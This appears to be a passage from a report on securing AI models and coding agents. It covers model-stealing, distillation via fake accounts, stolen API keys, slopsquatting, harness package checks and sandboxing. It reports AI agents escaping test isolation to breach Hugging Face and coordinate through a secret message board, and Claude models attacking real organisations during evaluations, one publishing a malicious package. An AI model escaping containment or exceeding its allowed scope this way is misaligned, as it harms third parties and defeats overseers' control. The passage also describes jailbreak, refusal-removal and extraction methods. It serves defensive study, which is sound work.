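The insurance company has this problem because it built its sorter from a model on Hugging Face. Anyone who identifies that model can download it and calculate gradients for a model very similar to the sorter. The customer could use those gradients to write his e-mail without seeing how the sorter labels it.

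### Should a defence depend on secrecy?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can replace a key in minutes, but a whole cipher takes much longer. Likewise, if an AI model's defence works only because attackers don't know how the model is built, one leak defeats it, and the developer can't quickly retrain a large model.

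AI may also be making secrecy less useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to understand unfamiliar systems, and concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. Anthropic was writing about companies' computers, not model weights, but attackers could also use AI to study an unfamiliar model.

The usual argument is that an imperfect defence can still be useful because attackers have limited time and money. Tests in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) support this. Anthropic protected a model with classifiers, which are separate models that check questions and answers, and invited outsiders to try to make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight.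 Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

Anthropic later used different classifiers on its public service. It says these are smaller and interrupt fewer harmless conversations, so they may be easier to beat than the ones in this test. Someone who spends 50 hours finding a method can also publish it for thousands of others to use. The classifiers therefore keep demanding extra effort from attackers only if the developer finds and blocks such methods quickly. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

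Kerckhoffs's principle is compatible with this reply. Anthropic had published the general method behind its classifiers, and getting past them still took days. Secrecy is useful as long as the developer also plans for losing it. But developers don't yet have a way to preserve a model's refusals once its weights are no longer secret, because someone with the weights can bypass the classifiers and train the refusals away.

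### Keys, limits and identity checks

Suppose the insurance company also pays for a commercial language model to handle difficult e-mails. The company's program sends an API key, a long secret string, with every request. The provider uses the key to bill the company, limit how much it uses the model, and cut off its access if necessary.

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. At 60 requests a minute, the 150,000 queries needed to estimate a gradient would take about 42 hours. An attacker with ten accounts could finish in just over four hours, so rate limits only work well if opening accounts is difficult.

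Identity checks make unauthorised access more difficult. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity to use its latest models. Forrester expected the check to require a government photo ID from a permitted country and to tie each developer to one organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). The analyst Avivah Litan said in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that this verifies the organisation, not each person who uses its account.

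Providers also refuse customers in some countries. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Such rules depend on the provider knowing where a customer is, and a reseller in another country can hide that.

A provider can also withhold outputs such as probabilities or the model's intermediate reasoning, or offer the model only inside a narrower product. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could use Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, to scan their own code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the scanning product returns only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and refuses requests to carry out an attack. Someone who stole a customer's account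 would get much less than the full model.

### Vetted access to less restricted models

A model that can find security flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. Their requests often look the same, so a filter based only on the request will block some defenders or help some attackers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began relaxing the filters for people who prove who they are and what work they do.

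OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August the leading models were still frequently refusing many cyber defenders' requests.

That month, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for jobs such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI measured how often each combination completed advanced requests, for example to bypass a login or chain several flaws together:

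| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but this made almost no difference in OpenAI's own test because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses the requests. OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer them. The test covers only the riskiest kinds of request, so Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work. Vetting is almost the only safeguard on Red, so anyone who stole a Red account would have a model that completes 19 out of 20 such requests.

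OpenAI also checks how approved people sign in. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals need a government ID check and a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, because the passkey's secret must never leave the physical key. An organisation that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model, needs separate approval and can connect only from network addresses it has registered.

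Vetting can go wrong. OpenAI found an error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and asked their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI didn't explain the error or say how many accounts were affected.

In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It withheld the model from everyone else because the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

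In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers that include newer Mythos models. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
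| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

Within six months, access to Mythos-class models grew from about 50 chosen organisations to anyone with a paid plan who passes an identity check and describes suitable security work. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

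Other rules prevent approved companies from passing on their access. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude in work for a customer, and the customer can't write prompts or see the model's raw answers. Anthropic also keeps records of how most members use the models so it can look for misuse.

Much of this depends on applicants telling the truth. Organisations declare that they use strong logins and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic can enforce the rule on keys in its own developer console, but it's harder to verify that a company runs background checks. Proof of identity makes people easier to trace afterwards, but it doesn't show that their intentions are good. There seems to be no published figure for misuse by approved users of either programme.

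### Early methods of copying a model

Each answer from a model is a clue to how it works, and for a simple model, a few clues are enough. Suppose the sorter used only two facts about an e-mail: the number of exclamation marks, x1, and whether it contains the word "leak", x2. It multiplies them by the weights w1 and w2, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. The formula ln(p/(1−p)) turns the probability back into the total, so three queries reveal all three unknown numbers:

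```
x1   x2   p      ln(p/(1-p))
0    0    0.12       -2         b  = -2
1    0    0.27       -1         w1 =  1
0    1    0.73       +1         w2 =  3
```

If the service returned only labels, the attacker would see "not urgent", "not urgent" and "urgent", which fit countless combinations of weights.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr, Fan Zhang and colleagues copied models from real services by querying them. Copying a model for recognising handwritten digits from Amazon's machine learning service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Hiding the probabilities that a model returned with its answers increased the number of queries an attacker needed but didn't prevent copying.

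Language models have far too many weights to copy like this, but an attacker can recover part of one. The last layer turns a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. The scores therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can count those ways to find the model's width, then reconstruct the last layer up to a change of coordinates.

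In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models from the models' answers, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Nobody appears to have shown how to recover the remaining layers of a large commercial model this way.

### Distillation through false accounts

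A competitor can train its own model to behave like another developer's without having the original weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and those grades are then used in training. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is contentious.

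Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

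The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from proxy services that run large networks of accounts and replace any that a provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The individual requests also looked harmless, and one typical prompt asked Claude to act as a careful data analyst. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns only by comparing accounts, which sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, were active at the same times and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

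Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story in Internazionale, reports over 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active, each averaged about 860 requests on the busiest day, or one every 100 seconds. A strict daily limit might have slowed this campaign, but would also have affected legitimate customers who automate their work.

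Moonshot allegedly made another 23 million exchanges in those months through 5,380 accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' questions to Claude and used the answers for training. Some questions contained sensitive information, including working credentials for a Russian government database.

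None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in September. China's embassy in Washington denied earlier US accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

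The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other providers. The US government has since made similar accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on 8 September. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

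It is less clear how much the copying helped. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure its role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but it doesn't measure how much the company's model improved.

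Blocking false accounts won't stop developers from training on the outputs of another company's model, because they can also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts from data vendors. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the US government's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

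### Running a model on someone else's account

Someone with a stolen API key or cloud account can use a model without passing any identity check, because the real owner has already passed it. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The victim pays the bill, and the provider's records show the victim's name. Sysdig, which named the practice in 2024, estimated that one stolen cloud account could cost its owner over $46,000 a day at maximum use.

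The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 may have supplied more such accounts. According to Martin, Wiz said the attacker's tests of stolen Amazon credentials matched this pattern. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, so the number that paid for someone else's use is unknown.

Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic now requires keys in its vetted programme to expire after seven days. Under that rule, the criminals would have had to steal at least two more keys to continue for as long as they did.

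One of these criminals also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. The insurance company should therefore never put its API key in an app that customers install. It can keep the key on its own server, set a monthly spending limit, and ask for an alert when use rises suddenly. A spending limit caps the bill but doesn't stop a thief who uses only a little each day.

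API keys from vetted organisations are especially valuable because they come with fewer restrictions. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch for sales of leaked keys, particularly those from organisations exempt from its classifiers. In its vetted programme, Anthropic doesn't allow API keys for the Red Team and Specialized tiers on its developer console.

### Once the weights are public

All the methods in this section require the model to run on a computer the provider controls. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a key, a rate limit or an identity check. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it on a stranger's machine. A company that hosts an open model can still vet its customers, but those it rejects can go to another host.

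The user can also remove the model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one GPU and less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in one test.

Open models also weaken the controls on closed ones. Tom's Hardware notes that many leading Chinese models have open weights, so abilities distilled from a restricted model can end up in a model that anyone can download. Attacks developed on such a model may also transfer better to the restricted one, as seems to have happened with Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

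The largest open models still need expensive processors that most home computers lack, but people can rent the hardware by the hour. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in an open model after its release, the developer can publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

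## What changes when AI agents install packages and hold credentials?

A coding agent can choose and install packages without anyone reviewing them first, and it usually works with its user's credentials. It also reads text written by strangers and may follow instructions hidden in that text. A team that relied on engineers to notice odd package names or refuse strange requests now needs controls that work without those checks.

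Suppose the insurance engineer asks an agent to make the e-mail sorter read attached spreadsheets. The agent picks a library, adds it to the project's dependency file, runs the installer, and reads the library's documentation. Its commands run under her account, so it can reach the customer e-mails, her cloud keys and her GitHub token. She may look only at the finished program.

### Package names that models invent

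Security researchers call it slopsquatting when an attacker registers malicious packages under names that language models have invented.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers, also asked each model which packages the task needed, and checked all the names against full lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

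An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model keeps repeating it. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages.

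Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported higher rates, 4.6% to 6.1%. A Python package and the module that programs import from it can have different names, so some correct import statements were mistaken for invented packages. The current version removes the common mismatches and checks the remaining names against the live registries.

In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 package names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) had found that newer models mostly invent one-off names, and Churilov's data partly support this, since the 104 names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names invented. But the 104 names account for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker could therefore target a short list, although the registries' rules block some of those names.

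Few attackers seem to have registered these invented names yet. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect 22 of them. If 3% of a model's answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names exist by the time someone installs them, about one answer in 3,300 leads to a stranger's package. A company that sends 1,000 coding requests a day would get such an answer every three or four days. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

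Users can also supply the false name themselves. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request to use an npm package that doesn't exist. One answer included an install command, configuration options and a security tip. The model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft, which would make a reader less likely to check whether it exists.

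### Checking names and versions automatically

An agent that tries to install a non-existent package gets an error and can choose another. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, so the rates may overstate the risk for them. But once an attacker has registered the name, a lookup only confirms that the package exists.

Giving a model search results before it answers also reduces how often it invents package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the rate for Python fell from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Some of the models were very small, which may explain the high starting rate.

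A stricter method puts the check in the agent's harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a check that looks up each package when an agent tries to add it to a project. If the package doesn't exist or the requested version is outdated, the harness blocks the change and shows the agent what to correct.

The test of the check covered 60 programming tasks, each run three times. Without the check, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With the check, among runs that began with an outdated version, 93% of Opus's and 96% of DeepSeek's ended on the newest one. Most of Opus's errors came from GitHub workflows, where both models wrote version numbers from memory and the numbers were outdated every time. Excluding those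 workflows, the error rates without the check fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither model chose an outdated version from PyPI, mainly because the install commands they used looked up the newest one.

A check that always requires the newest version conflicts with a dependency cooldown. While LiteLLM 1.82.8 was on PyPI, the check would have rejected a safe older version and recommended the malicious one. A team could change the check to accept the newest release that is at least three days old, with an exception for security fixes.

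In 11 runs, DeepSeek identified the check's correction as a possible prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model), often because the version was newer than its training data. Opus did not, because Claude Code labels these messages and instructs the model to treat them as the user's. Without such a label, a model has little evidence of whether an instruction comes from a safeguard or an attacker.

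Attackers can also plant text that leads an agent to a package of their choice. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) examines this kind of attack in agent skills, sets of instructions that users add to an agent. Sharma and colleagues cite another study in which researchers altered a project's setup instructions. A check on install commands stopped 10 of the researchers' 11 attacks.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes on GitHub. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and people may have had different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that agents are more careless.

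### Why asking the user is not enough

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands can easily approve a harmful one.

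Permission prompts also fail when the user has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude followed the instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have reliably stopped the theft.

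Software can make some of these decisions instead. Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic uses it alongside fixed limits on what the agent can reach.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project folder but write only inside it, and it blocks network connections by default. The operating system enforces these limits whatever the model does. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent has to ask only when an action would exceed the limits. The agent can still read a key stored elsewhere, but the network block prevents it from sending the key to an outsider.

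Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer still. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay outside it, and the virtual machine gets a token with limited permissions for one session, which the company can revoke without affecting the user's own login. LiteLLM's agent platform, by contrast, held a GitHub organisation owner's token.

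The insurance company could give its agent a separate account that can propose changes to the e-mail sorter but can't approve or publish them. The agent would work with invented e-mails and install packages only from the company's internal mirror. If it followed a malicious instruction, it could still damage the project folder or write bad code, so a colleague would have to review its work.

Egress control needs care because allowing an agent to connect to a service also allows everything that service can do. An outside researcher showed that files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which the agent had to reach to work. Anthropic now accepts such requests only with the session's own token. It says that it had built the failed part itself and that the isolation software it took from others has been dependable.

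### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability.

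Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also accessed production credentials and some internal data.

The boundary failed at Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. OpenAI's technical report says Artifactory had a previously unknown flaw. If agents can reach an internal mirror like this from their sandbox, a flaw in the mirror also weakens the sandbox, so the insurance company would need to update and monitor its own mirror as carefully as the sandbox.

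OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these warning signs could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research organisations, to examine the incident. According to Fortune (2026), their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July and focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. It therefore does not independently assess how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

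OpenAI also tested which safeguards might have helped. CyberScoop quotes its finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the harness and standing instructions used for the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, though a flag stops an agent only if the system blocks the action or someone responds in time. These are the company's own tests. OpenAI was still pausing some work on its models when it published the report in August, and it had delayed the release of Astra.

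### Three organisations reached by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but developers run such tests many thousands of times.

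In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment, and in much of its reasoning it treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

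| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its PyPI package, then more of one security company's infrastructure | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped |

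The Mythos 5 incident resembled slopsquatting, with an AI agent as the attacker. The fictional company's setup instructions named a Python package that did not exist, and the model published a malicious package under that name. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installed PyPI packages to check them for malware. The malicious package stole credentials through the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. So the rule that a package sandbox should hold nothing valuable applies to security companies' scanners too.

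Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, but cautions that three incidents in different settings are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Irregular was also the outside tester in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. A testing company is also a supplier, and its mistakes can affect several developers.

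### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company's tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It then added a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

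Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow stricter rules. The test environment should have no internet access by default and connect only to the model, with the API keys stored outside the environment. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation and monitor the agent as it works. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target may look for another one.

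An agent's prompt should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than a statement that the agent has no access. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

Some tests need internet access, so isolation can't be the only safeguard. In a separate case reported on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For tests of unreleased models that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its permitted scope.

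Anthropic had already begun to strengthen its wider security in April. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by other companies.

### Agents that review software

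The abilities that make agents dangerous in these tests can also help defenders. Tom's Hardware reports that Firefox developer Mozilla fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities with the help of Claude Mythos, but notes that other models might have found them too. A count of fixes is better evidence than a count of alerts because developers judged each problem worth correcting, but it doesn't show how many flaws the model missed or how much time people spent on false alarms.

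Finding accidental flaws is also a different task from recognising malicious code. An agent could read every new LiteLLM release, but most of its alerts could still be false, as with other detectors. The author of a malicious package can write comments or documentation to mislead the agent that reviews it.

Simple checks are better than a model's judgment for questions with a definite answer. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were real, and three were right more than 75% of the time. A registry lookup can settle the question almost every time.

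The insurance company could have an agent compare each new release with the previous one and list any new startup files, network connections or commands. The agent would need no credentials or internet access for this, and it shouldn't be able to approve the package. An engineer could then read the parts the agent flagged before adding the new version to the mirror.

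## What do these controls cost?

Vetting and access control make people wait, take up staff time and somewhat limit people's freedom to experiment and share. A few controls that require little time or effort would have blocked many of the attacks described so far. Controls meant to stop state attackers are far more burdensome, because they change where people work, which tools they use and whom they can talk to.

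### Delay: when a cooldown holds back a fix

A dependency cooldown holds back every new release, whether it contains malware or a fix for a known flaw. LiteLLM's users needed to avoid a new release that contained malware in March 2026, then install one that fixed a known flaw about a month later, in April.

The April flaw was in the part of LiteLLM's gateway that checks API keys. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208*, written for the security company Sysdig, that anyone who could connect to the gateway could read its database without logging in. The database holds the gateway operator's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so a thief could have run models at the operator's expense.

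LiteLLM says it released the fix before publishing the advisory so that readers would have something to install. The release date below comes from The Hacker News (2026) and the other times from Clark.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fixed version, 1.83.7 |
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes the advisory on its own GitHub page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | The advisory enters GitHub's global database, which update tools read |
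| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig sees the first attempt to exploit the flaw |

The first attempt came 36 hours after the advisory entered the database, but more than five days after LiteLLM published it. These intervals use Sysdig's time for the attempt because Sysdig recorded the traffic. The Hacker News gives a later time, but its figures contradict each other. The attacker went directly to the tables that hold the most valuable keys. Sysdig saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key, and it has not confirmed any compromise.

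Suppose the insurance company runs an affected version and every day installs the newest version its cooldown allows. The table shows when it would get the fix, first with the real dates and then as if LiteLLM had released the fix and the advisory together on 24 April.

| Case | Cooldown | Without a security exception | With a security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dates | 3 days | 22 April | 22 April |
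| Real dates | 7 days | 26 April | 24 April |
| Fix and advisory together | 3 days | 27 April | 24 April |
| Fix and advisory together | 7 days | 1 May | 24 April |

With the real dates, a three-day cooldown would have done no harm, because the company would still have had the fix at least three days before the first attempt. The exception would have made no difference, because an update tool relies on the advisory to identify a release that fixes a flaw, and this advisory reached the database about five days after the release, when the cooldown would already have ended.

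A careful engineer would probably not have spotted the fix sooner. LiteLLM's release notes, *Verify Docker Image Signature*, list about 75 changes, and the entry that appears to be the fix mentions a "parameterized query" but not security.

The exception matters more with a seven-day cooldown, the most common choice among early adopters. That cooldown would have ended on the day of the attack, possibly a few hours too late. If the fix and the advisory had appeared together, even a three-day cooldown would have left the gateway open to attack for about 36 hours after the first attempt.

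A short cooldown with an exception for security fixes is therefore the best general rule. Dependabot has worked this way by default since 14 July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* illustrates how quickly malicious releases usually disappear with the JavaScript packages chalk and debug, whose harmful versions were available for about two hours in September 2025.

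A team that can't upgrade at once can often reduce the risk another way. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a setting that blocks the route to the April flaw. Clark also advises keeping such gateways off the public internet. If the insurance company's gateway had accepted connections only from the company's own network, an outsider could not have reached the flaw, and the company could have waited three days with much less risk.

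### Labour: who does the checking?

Few teams would have time to read every new release. In Montaruli and colleagues' trial of an automated detector, a large software company's Python dependencies had about 43 new releases a day. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take nearly 11 hours a day, while checking the detector's false alarms would take less than 20 minutes. Automated screening makes the work manageable, provided that it catches real attacks.

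A team also has to make each update work with the rest of its software. Nguyen and colleagues examined 753 posts about security from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and found that incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems. Earlier research cited by Tanaka and colleagues found that projects that received automatic update proposals updated 1.6 times as often as others, but accepted only about a third of the proposals. Developers worried mainly that updates would break their software and take effort to adapt to.

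Of the 135 projects that had adopted a cooldown in Dependabot, six did so mainly to reduce this work by receiving fewer proposals. A cooldown probably saves little work on a package like LiteLLM, which has a new release almost every day, because a release also passes the cooldown almost every day.

Lists of components are easy to generate but take work to keep current and use. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, reports that software vendors expected to pass the cost on to customers. Some business customers were willing to pay, while others feared higher prices without a clear benefit. The review also cites researchers who doubt that the security gained always justifies the expense.

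Even security-focused companies have adopted these practices unevenly. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) draws on 61 interviews at nine such companies. Average adoption was 0.72 for both security policies and secure development environments, which the companies had worked on before supply chain attacks became a priority. It was only 0.23 or 0.24 for some other practices.

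Package maintainers, many of them volunteers, do much of the remaining work. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication from anyone who publishes a package. It also asks maintainers to adopt Trusted Publishing and secure their release workflows. Most of this is setup work, but maintainers do it for the benefit of users who may never contribute anything.

Some controls don't suit a project with one maintainer. Two-party authorization needs a second person, and a volunteer may not have one. PyPI suggests a release step that waits for approval from the maintainer's own GitHub account. This makes a stolen token less useful, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls that account.

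Projects with more people also seem to adopt protections sooner. The projects with a Dependabot cooldown had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the others. The difference is consistent with a shortage of people keeping the others from adopting one, but the study doesn't show that it did.

PyPI has few people for this work. It names two security specialists, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, whose jobs depend on outside funding from Alpha-Omega. Their work protects every company that installs Python packages, including those that pay nothing towards it. PyPI asks companies to sponsor or donate to the foundation that runs it. The insurance company might prevent more attacks by making a modest donation than by spending the same money to read package code itself.

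### Research speed

Security measures slow research, and most of the evidence about how much comes from expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect minimal friction at the two lowest of their insight security levels (ISLs). At ISL3, staff would notice the restrictions, which include bans on USB drives and on using personal devices for AI research, and limits on copying text or taking screenshots.

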